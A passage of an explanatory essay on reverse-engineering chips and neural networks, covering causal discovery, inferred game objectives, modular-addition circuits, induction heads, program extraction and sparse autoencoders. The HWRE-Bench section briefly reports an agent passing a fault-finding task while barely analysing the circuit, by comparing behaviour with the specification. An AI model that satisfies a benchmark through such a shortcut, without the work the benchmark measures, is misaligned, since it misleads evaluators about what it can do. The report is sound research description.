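A few years later, Wang and Kording (2022) used the same chip and three games in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*. They tried to work out which transistors affect which others from recordings alone. To get the right answers, they perturbed each transistor that behaved differently from the rest and noted which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs showed a real effect. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict from the undisturbed recordings of two transistors whether the first affects the second.

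The researchers trained the transformer on pairs of transistors from one half of the chip and tested it on pairs from the other half while the chip ran Donkey Kong. It clearly outperformed Granger causality and two other standard methods. But its training required thousands of correct answers, which the researchers could get only by experimenting on the same chip. It also outputs a list of links between transistors, so someone would still have to work out which transistors make up a register or an adder.

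Language-model agents can now do more, though the evidence comes from other chips. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the physical layouts of newly designed circuits with all internal names removed. In one task, the agent received a specification and a circuit of 2,072 standard components with eight planted faults, and had to write tests that exposed each fault. GPT-6.1-sol wrote its own software to trace the metal connections and passed in two of four valid runs. When given a list of components and connections, it passed in three of five. In a separate case, an agent took less than ten minutes to turn the layout of an accelerator chip into a model that matched the chip's behaviour on every clock cycle.

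An exact model isn't necessarily an explanation. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that reverse engineering should produce a summary that is both faithful and economical. The Visual6502 wiring is faithful enough to run Donkey Kong, but with 3,510 transistors it isn't economical. Zhou and colleagues had the same concern, so they designed their tasks to give a score of zero to any agent that returned a copy of the wiring.

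Even this didn't guarantee that the agents had studied the circuit. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the fault-finding task, the share of GPT-6.1-sol's actions spent analysing the wiring fell from 33% to 2%, but it succeeded about as often. It had written a model from the specification and looked for differences between the model's behaviour and the circuit's. The specification described what the chip was supposed to do, and Jonas and Kording had no such description. In a harder task, the agent had to write software to control an undocumented device, and it passed in one of only two valid runs.

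### Inferring an objective from memory

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, studied the memory of the Nintendo Entertainment System and ignored its processor. The paper appeared at SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke research, but its two programs are real. The first, learnfun, takes a short recording of a person playing a game and infers an objective from it. The second, playfun, looks for button presses that advance that objective.

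The console has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and games usually keep each important fact in a fixed place. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the number of lives, another the world and another the level within that world. Murphy didn't give learnfun any of this information. He built it on only one assumption, that winning makes numbers in memory go up.

A single byte often isn't enough to measure progress. For example, world 1-4 leads to world 2-1, so the level number falls from 4 to 1 as the player advances. Murphy therefore compared lists of bytes the way a dictionary orders words. The first byte decides which of two moments is further along, the second matters only if the first bytes are equal, and so on down the list.

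To build a list, learnfun starts with nothing and adds one byte at a time. It looks at each pair of consecutive moments that are equal on every byte already in the list. A new byte can join if it never falls between the two moments of such a pair and rises at least once. Here is an invented recording with three bytes:

| Moment | Level | Screen position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
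| 2 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 120 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 40 | 3 |

Level can come first in the list because it never falls. Screen position can come second because it falls only when the new level begins, from 120 to 5. Only moments 2 and 3 have the same level and position, and the score rises between them, so score comes third.

But learnfun chooses at random among the bytes it could add, so it could just as easily start with the score. Position can't come next, because its value decreases between moments 4 and 5 while the score stays the same. Level has to be added before position to separate those two moments, so the list becomes score, level, position.

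Both lists put the six moments in the order they happened, but they rank possible next moves differently. Suppose that from moment 6 the player can either run on to position 90 or go back to position 20 for a coin that raises the score to 4. The first list ranks running on higher and counts going back as a loss, while the second ranks getting the coin higher. The recording contains no such choice, so it can't show which the player would prefer. This is a common problem when inferring goals from behaviour.

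In practice, learnfun generates many lists. Some have to hold for the whole recording, and others only for a tenth of it or for every hundredth frame, because Mario sometimes has to step back to get around an obstacle. To weight each list, learnfun ranks all the values the list took during the recording, from lowest to highest, and measures how far up this ranking the game moved between the first frame and the last. In the example, both lists go from the lowest of six values to the highest and get a weight of 5/6, and a byte that only counts frames would get the same weight. The weights therefore don't settle the disagreement either.

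To find good moves, Playfun first tried every combination of the eight buttons on each frame and kept the best. Mario mostly twitched in place, because one frame of input rarely makes visible progress. Murphy's later version strings together ten-frame chunks of the human player's button presses into 40 possible futures, each lasting up to 13 seconds. It tries the opening of each future, tests how the game could continue from there, then returns to the saved starting point and commits to the opening with the best prospects. An hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of play.

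In world 1-2, Mario would jump up to a dead-end ledge for four coins and stay there until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends on this problem, mostly working on the search. While writing the paper, Murphy found that the formula for the weights mistakenly rewarded lists for starting high. With the formula corrected, Mario took the coins, jumped straight back down and finished the level. Murphy concluded that the inferred objective needed more work than the search did.

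### Where the inferred objective failed

The paper covers seven games, with very mixed results, though the abstract of a later Strange Loop talk, *Learnfun and Playfun*, describes the method as working on dozens of games without modification. Murphy had tuned the settings on Super Mario Bros., where the program reliably finished the first two levels and found a bug that let Mario "stomp" on an enemy above him. With the same settings, it completed more levels of Bubble Bobble than Murphy had in the recording, although that game has no simple direction of progress.

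In Tetris, the player has to pack falling blocks into complete lines. The program stacked the blocks badly and completed no lines. Just before the last block would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. Murphy's explanation is that placing a block earns a few points, so dropping each one as soon as possible looks like progress. The form of the objective may have made this worse, since a dictionary-style comparison shows that the score has risen but not by how much. The program had probably found the score, but not the player's goal of completing lines.

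The same gap appeared elsewhere. At the start of world 1-3, Mario jumped into a pit that was easy to avoid. Murphy thought this was the best option under the inferred objective, which didn't include lives and treated going back one screen as a small loss. In Karate Kid, the player has to reduce the opponent's health, but learnfun can only use bytes that go up. The program still got further than Murphy's recording, reaching the final round of the opening tournament. In Bubble Bobble, it paused for about a thousand frames when in danger, possibly because some bytes, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

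The program failed at Pac-Man for a different reason. The score is a reasonable objective there, and the program dodged ghosts with great skill, but it died on the first level with 13 dots left. None of the futures it was considering reached those dots, so its search couldn't guide it toward them. It would be hard to distinguish this failure from a bad objective by watching the play alone. Murphy could do so only because he knew the game and how the program searched.

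### A map of Atari memory

Murphy's programs never identify what any byte means. For the Atari, Anand and colleagues collected that information in the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, which supplied the labels for their probes. They used the annotated listings to find the bytes that held important variables, then wrote software that reads those bytes and labels the state of the game on every frame. For Breakout, the software labels 35 variables: one for the paddle's position, two for the ball's, one in a group for scores, clocks and lives, and 31 others that mostly record which bricks remain. For Pong, it labels six.

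*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) found that knowing which byte to read often isn't enough. Kangaroo stores the player's height as category codes. In River Raid, the program has to add an offset to get the player's position, and has to reconstruct other objects' positions from a grid. Some games pack an object's type, its direction and part of its position into one byte.

To work out these rules, Delfosse and colleagues had people and programs play the games while software tracked the objects on the screen by colour. They looked for correlations between each object's properties and each of the 128 bytes, and they could also change a byte and see what moved. Jonas and Kording combined correlation and intervention in much the same way on the chip, but Delfosse and colleagues had a list of the objects in each game and could check their guesses against the screen.

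In seven games, the objects reconstructed from memory matched those on the screen with an average score of 94%, where 100% would mean no missing or extra objects. Some mismatches occurred because memory contained more than the screen showed. For instance, the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blink, but their positions stay in memory when they aren't visible.

Neither project had to infer the player's goal, and the labels don't always help with that. For Pitfall, Anand and colleagues list five variables, all of them positions. An analyst could use those labels to track the player's movements, but would have to find the score, the clock and the number of lives elsewhere.

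## Working out an algorithm from a network's weights

An analyst who wants to know what algorithm a trained network uses has to work it out from the weights. The best-known success is a network that does arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, then worked out how it did so. Adding modulo 113 means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

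A transformer takes in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Here they were the numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign. A weight matrix called the embedding turns each token into a list of numbers (here 128). Components called attention heads then move information between tokens, and a layer of neurons (here 512) transforms the result. An output matrix gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and the model outputs the answer with the highest score. Each number is a separate symbol, and nothing in this set-up marks 5 as the number after 4.

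The training data contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The network first memorised these and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other questions rose to nearly 100%, so by then it had some general method.

### Addition on a circle

The first evidence of the method was in the embedding. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to it to see which frequencies appear as the token runs from 0 to 112. Random weights would contain a little of every frequency, but the embedding had only six sizeable ones out of 56. The later parts of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

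A frequency of 14 means that counting through all 113 numbers goes round a circle 14 times. The number a is at 14a/113 of a turn, and the embedding stores this position as a cosine and a sine, the two coordinates of a point on the circle. Ignoring complete turns, 100 is at 44/113 of a turn and 20 is at 54/113. Adding the two angles gives 98/113, which is the position of 7, because sums above 112 wrap round automatically.

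The network has coordinates rather than angles, so it can't simply add them. It uses identities from school trigonometry instead. If w is 2π × 14/113, then:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and neurons compute these. The output matrix then compares the result with every candidate answer c, using one more identity:

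cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. But with only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well. For 100 + 20, the answer 15 is nearly indistinguishable from 7 at frequency 14, and it takes the other frequencies to separate them:

| Frequency | Score for 7 (right) | Score for 15 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
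| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

The real network doesn't give the five frequencies equal weight, but it adds them up in the same way.

### Testing the explanation

The beginning and end of this calculation are visible in the weights. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce the matrix that maps neurons to logits with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. To work out the middle steps, Nanda and colleagues also had to run the network and record its activations. The combination of neurons that feeds the cosine pattern at frequency 14 was 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), which is very nearly 44 times the first identity. For the ten combinations, the identities accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

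They then tested the formulas by intervening on the network. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits badly hurt its performance, while removing everything else from the logits cut the loss by 70%. I find it hard to think of better evidence than this last result, because it shows that what the explanation left out was making the network slightly worse.

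The analysts knew that the task was addition modulo 113 and could check all 12,769 questions, but the work still took a lot of manual effort. It showed that the network developed the circle method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while its performance on unseen questions stayed flat. Anyone who looked only at the network's answers during that time would have concluded that it was just memorising.

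### Clocks and pizzas

Another network can do the same task perfectly using a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. They called the method above the "clock" because it adds angles, much as three hours after 10 on a clock face is 1. The clock has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes possible. When they held attention constant across inputs, the network still placed the numbers on circles but used a method they called the "pizza".

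The pizza method averages the two points. The midpoint always lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the sum determines which line, so the network only has to work out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. This requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The score for an answer c is:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor shrinks as the two points move apart and reaches zero when they are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint cannot distinguish their different sums. The network compensates by using several circles, so that a pair nearly opposite on one is closer together on another.

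Analysts can test for the extra factor. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula only about 75%. They also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention increased. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that met a strict test for being circular, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the other methods for later study.

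Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They downloaded one network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues and grouped the neurons by frequency. In both networks, the inputs to each group formed a flat disc, the shape that adding two points on a circle produces. After a similar comparison across hundreds of newly trained networks, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise proposes one algorithm for all these networks, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller ones.

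Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied their inputs, before the activation function. If a neuron receives a sum of two cosines, the bend in its activation function produces some of the products used in the clock algorithm, so both descriptions could fit one network. All sides agree about the circles and the frequencies but disagree about whether a different middle step makes a different algorithm. That depends on how finely one divides algorithms, which can't be determined from the weights.

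### Where a head looks and what it copies

Analysts can read some of a language model's weights directly, even though the model has tens of thousands of tokens and no simple formula connects them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied attention-only transformers with one or two layers. Each attention head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. They pointed out that the query and key matrices matter only through their product, which determines which tokens the head attends to. The same is true of the value and output matrices, whose product determines what the head copies from those tokens.

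In a one-layer model, multiplying each product by the network's embedding and output matrices gives a table with a row and a column for every token. One table lists how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token. The other lists how much attending to an earlier token raises the score of each possible next token. An analyst can make both tables without running the model.

Researchers can use these tables to predict a model's mistakes. Suppose a head makes the model more likely to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". One table links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and the other links "keep" forward to "mind" and "bay". Neither table links all three words, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such mistakes by reading the tables.

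If a head copies, attending to a token should raise that token's score. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised the copying table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a mixture of inputs whose proportions it leaves unchanged. Here, a positive eigenvalue means that a group of tokens raises its own scores. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables. This is good evidence of copying on average, but a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it should copy.

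With two layers, heads can combine into the induction heads that Magin mentioned. Suppose a text contains "Ann Smith" and later reaches "Ann" again. A first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it, so at "Smith" it has stored the information that "Ann" came just before. At the second "Ann", the induction head attends to "Smith" because "Ann" is stored there, and raises the score of "Smith" as the next word.

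If this explanation is right, two tables computed from the weights should match each token with itself. One comes from multiplying the matrices along the path from the first-layer head into the induction head's query-key product, and the other is the induction head's own copying table. Elhage and colleagues plotted every head by how positive the eigenvalues of these two tables were, and all the induction heads were in the corner where both were most positive. They had originally noticed these heads because the first product was large, but a large product could also have been negative. They then ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of normal text is useless, and the heads attended to the right places.

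Full language models are much harder to work out, because they include the layers of neurons that Elhage and colleagues left out, which make up about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues understood even their one-layer model only as someone can understand a large database. They knew how it worked, but it contained far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

### From weights to code

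In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to automate working out a network's algorithm. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers called the hidden state from each item to the next. MIPS first looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs.

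That second step, the simplification, can make the program much easier to understand. One network had learned to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplification, MIPS produced a correct program with five variables that started at values such as 198 and 483 and depended on one another in complicated ways. With it, the five variables held the last five numbers, and the program added them.

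Next, MIPS runs the network and looks for whole numbers or bits in its hidden states. If a value is only ever 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the network is probably storing 1, 2, 4 and 5 in a stretched and shifted form. In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which is enough to encode two bits. MIPS tabulated how the bits changed, found short formulas that fitted the table and wrote them in Python. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry, as in addition on paper. Michaud and colleagues proved, with some manual work, that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

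MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. The networks had learned all 62 perfectly, so the other 30 were failures to extract the algorithm. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest language models, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs alone, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed. Some networks, including those that found the most common number in a list, used continuous quantities, so MIPS had no discrete states to find. In others, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no short formula fitted it. MIPS also scales poorly because it tries every way of assigning clusters to bit patterns. There are 24 ways with two bits, 40,320 with three and about 21 trillion with four.

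One response is to train networks that are easier to translate. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, built a transformer in which each attention head can fetch only one value from elsewhere in the list and each small block of neurons does arithmetic on just two values. This avoids superposition, and the extracted programs can handle continuous quantities. The method does about as well as MIPS on the discrete tasks that both were tested on. The restrictions have to be there during training, so an analyst can't use this method on an ordinary network that somebody else has already trained.

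*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts short programs from transformers that were each trained on a single artificial task. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to describe what transformers compute. The paper found that transformers that still work on inputs longer than those in their training data often implement readable programs. It is still unknown whether language models contain similar programs for their many tasks.

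For real language models, *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes a looser approach. A language model receives a summary of which tokens an attention head attends to and writes Python programs that predict this attention pattern from the text. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three models (the largest was Llama-3B) with such programs raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The programs are useful approximations, but they reproduce only where each head attends, not what it copies.

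A network can be translated exactly into code from its weights alone if it is tidy enough. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, agents translated a Breakout network into Python without running the network, and the Python program chose the same move in all 49,189 states tested. However, a language model had written that network's weights directly and left most of them at zero.

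### Tiny networks that resist explanation

*AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next larger one that its researchers studied in depth has 432, and they haven't fully understood it.

ARC's definition of understanding requires an explanation that predicts a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without testing it on examples. The explanation also can't rely on coincidences whose surprise, measured in bits, exceeds what training could have put into the network.

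The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters. It receives two numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller one. It chooses between the two positions using a weighted difference of the inputs, with different weights in each of six regions. In four regions, checking which weight is larger is enough to verify the answer. In the other two, the network's accuracy depends on how close the weights are to equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated a failure rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The checks added up to about 40 bits of surprise, plausibly no more than training had to supply.

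The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden units do. One tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and another tracks how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Others find the maximum with one particular number left out. This helps because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate, but it needed 22 hidden units. Most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to the hand-built version. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

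Five frequencies explain nearly all of the modular addition network's behavior, even though it has more than 200,000 parameters. The explanation is short because no number has a special position on a circle, so the same formula covers all 12,769 questions. A network with few parameters can still behave in a great many different ways. ARC could check six regions one by one, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and a recurrent network gets deeper with every item it processes. The 432-parameter network may still have a short explanation, but its small size is no reason to expect one.

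### A function without a purpose

Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a public puzzle in which solvers weren't told what the network was for, whereas Nanda and ARC's researchers knew this about their networks before they started. Jane Street, a trading firm, published the network with all its weights and one example input, "vegetable dog", which gave the output 0. Almost every other input also gave 0.

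A university student named Alex saw that every weight in the last layer was a whole number, so someone had designed the network by hand. Jane Street had suggested starting with the last two layers. There, Alex found three copies of a calculation on a 16-byte number. For each byte v and a fixed value x, the network computed:

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so this equals 1 if v is x and 0 for any other whole number. The final unit added the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it gave 1 only if all 16 bytes matched. The network was therefore comparing a stored number with something Alex had yet to identify.

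Alex removed units that only passed values along and merged duplicates, reducing about 2 million units to 75,000, but automatic solvers still couldn't find an input that gave 1. Alex then made progress by considering why the network existed. It was a puzzle, so it had to be solvable, but not by brute-force search through the network. This suggested a hash function, which turns text into a number in a way that is hard to reverse. The layer widths, which repeated in 32 identical blocks, also suggested one. Alex tried common hash functions on some inputs and found that the outputs of one, MD5, matched the values in the second-to-last layer. The right input was a pair of English words, which Alex found by trying words from a large enough list.

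The network outputs 1 if the MD5 hash of the input equals a stored number, and 0 otherwise. A simple password check could do the same. Jane Street made the network as a puzzle, partly to find people it might want to hire, but nothing in the weights distinguishes that purpose from guarding an account.

Before finding the answer, Alex also noticed that the network gave the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. Alex spent two days tracing the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of a long input in one byte instead of two. Alex thought this might be a deliberate weakness that would make the hash reversible, worked out exactly how it behaved, and wrote to Jane Street about it. Jane Street replied that the bug was an accident.

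## Grouping a network's numbers into concepts

For most of the networks in the previous section, analysts had some units to start from. Nanda and colleagues could look for waves because they knew that their network did arithmetic, and Alex found whole bytes because a person had built the puzzle. An analyst of an ordinary language model has much less information to start from. The neuron is the obvious unit, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that some neurons in image-recognition networks match a single visual property, such as a curve or a dog's snout, but that this seems to be rare in large language models. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that attention heads also respond to unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse to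 serve as units.

Superposition would explain this. A network that stores each feature as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, can store more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. Given a list x, the network stores h = Wx and outputs ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction that stores one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, measures how far h lies along each of those directions.

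Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, and only two numbers to store them in. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. Leaving out the bias b, the network gives these results:

| Active features | Stored point | Readout for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
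| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the readouts for B and C are each −0.5, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. ReLU sets both to zero, so the answer is exactly right. When A and B are both active, each lowers the other's readout by half. When all three are active, they cancel to zero.

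This arrangement works well only if the features are rarely active together. If each one is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 1% of the cases where any are active. The network can then store three features in two dimensions and make few mistakes. In an experiment with five features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the network kept only the two most important features when all five were often active. When the features were rarely active, it stored more. Networks without the ReLU never did this, since they had no way to remove the interference. In larger examples, the features formed pentagons and tetrahedrons, though the researchers thought such neat shapes might be partly specific to their toy networks.

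An analyst who examined the two stored numbers separately would learn little. The first is 1 for A and −0.5 for either B or C, so all three affect it. The numbers also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating the triangle by any angle leaves WᵀW, and therefore every output, the same, even though the stored numbers change. If an activation function were applied to the stored numbers, the choice of axes would no longer be arbitrary.

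### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues mostly had one definition of a feature in mind: a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. That suggests building the larger network. A sparse autoencoder does this for the activations at one point in a model. It takes a list of activations, x, and computes:

f(x) = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f(x) + b₂

The first line is the encoder. It turns x into a longer list, f(x), and the function σ keeps the entries from being negative and makes most of them zero. The second line is the decoder, which tries to rebuild x from the few entries that remain. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the original activations, and together these columns form the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual form of the loss:

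L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is zero when the autoencoder rebuilds the activations exactly. The second penalises it for using many entries, and λ sets how heavily. S is often the sum of the entries. (Some designs add a third term, for example to bring back entries that never activate. Others, called TopK, keep a fixed number of the largest entries.)

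The toy triangle shows why both terms are necessary. Its three directions add up to zero, so a list of 1, 0, 0 describes the same point as 2, 1, 1. Both lists give the same reconstruction error, but the first, which is the right one, has a lower penalty.

The penalty can also favour a wrong description. When A and B are both active, the correct list is 1, 1, 0, which has a penalty of 2. A fourth direction pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would describe the same point with a single entry of 1, halving the penalty. If A and B are active together often enough, an autoencoder with room for a fourth entry may learn "A and B" as a separate feature, even though the network has only three.

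After training, researchers usually label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do so. They have applied the method to very large models, including GPT-4, for which the dictionary had 16 million entries. But the reconstructions lose a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's version, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

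### Dictionaries that disagree

If the features really exist in the network, a good method should keep finding the same ones. Leask and colleagues describe feature splitting, an early sign of trouble. A small dictionary had one entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. One could see this as useful added detail, like that of a larger-scale map.

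Leask and colleagues tested that idea by moving entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An entry that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. They found many of both kinds in GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. So the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but the larger ones weren't simply more complete versions of them.

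Some entries in the larger dictionaries were also combinations of simpler concepts, as in the toy case. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six entries, one for each colour and shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, with only one active at a time. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It broke an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

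A related problem is absorption, in which a specific entry activates in place of a general one on some inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of an entry for words that start with L. If the dictionary also has an entry for "lion", the general entry may stay at zero on that word. An analyst who relied on the general entry to find words starting with L would then miss "lion", and the entry's other activations would not reveal the gap.

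Paulo and Belrose kept the model, the data and the order of the data the same, and varied only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's weights before training. They paired up the entries of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Only 30% of entries were shared for Llama 3 8B, using dictionaries of 131,000 entries, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, using dictionaries of about 33,000. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other run.

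Many of these unshared entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would activate. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary pointed in a nearly unrelated direction. A single run therefore misses features an analyst would want.

But Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement among autoencoders with an older design, which uses ReLU and penalizes the sum of the entries. Earlier studies of that design, with smaller dictionaries for GPT-2, had found that over 90% of entries were shared. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. An average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most entries reappeared either nearly every time or almost never.

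Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of the stable entries, the ones that came back, and in a separate test removed four times as many unstable ones, to allow for the unstable ones being active less often. Removing the unstable entries did much less damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The unstable entries also tended to have cruder meanings. Automatic descriptions mentioned a "substring", or fragment of a word, for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

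The unstable entries differed individually between runs, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the activations each time, so they weren't just noise. The circles in the modular addition networks could produce this kind of instability, because any rotated pair of axes would describe them as well as the cosine and sine. An autoencoder whose entries are single directions may learn different ones each time, even if it has found the right circle.

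The figures of 30% and 75% come from different models and dictionary sizes, so they don't contradict each other. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew, and people most want large dictionaries for large models. The disagreement matters less to someone who wants to find one known concept, because they can try several dictionaries and use whichever works, which is roughly what Leask and colleagues recommend. Sharkey and colleagues mention that researchers still debate whether splitting is a problem at all. But some people hoped to list every feature in a model and then check a safety property, such as that the model will never lie. That requires a complete list, which no single dictionary provides. There is also no correct list to check a dictionary against, unlike with Laika's types.

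### Features in an untrained network

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how well people or language models can describe its entries. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this on networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights in Pythia language models with random numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model then described a sample of entries from each dictionary, and the researchers tested whether it could use a description to recognise the words that activated the entry.

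For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell to nearly the level of guessing, as they should have.

This is probably because text already has the kind of structure that autoencoders look for. Most words are rare, and even a random network produces similar activations each time the same word appears, so some entry can respond to "lion" alone. "Activates on the word lion" is then a correct description, but it describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

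This result is stronger evidence against the scores than against the features. Heap and colleagues also measured whether each entry responded to one word or many. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if the model builds up more abstract concepts. In the random models, entries in later layers still mostly responded to one or a few words. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smaller models. These results are a reason to run the same method on a randomised copy and give little weight to features that appear there too.

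### Transcoders and attribution graphs

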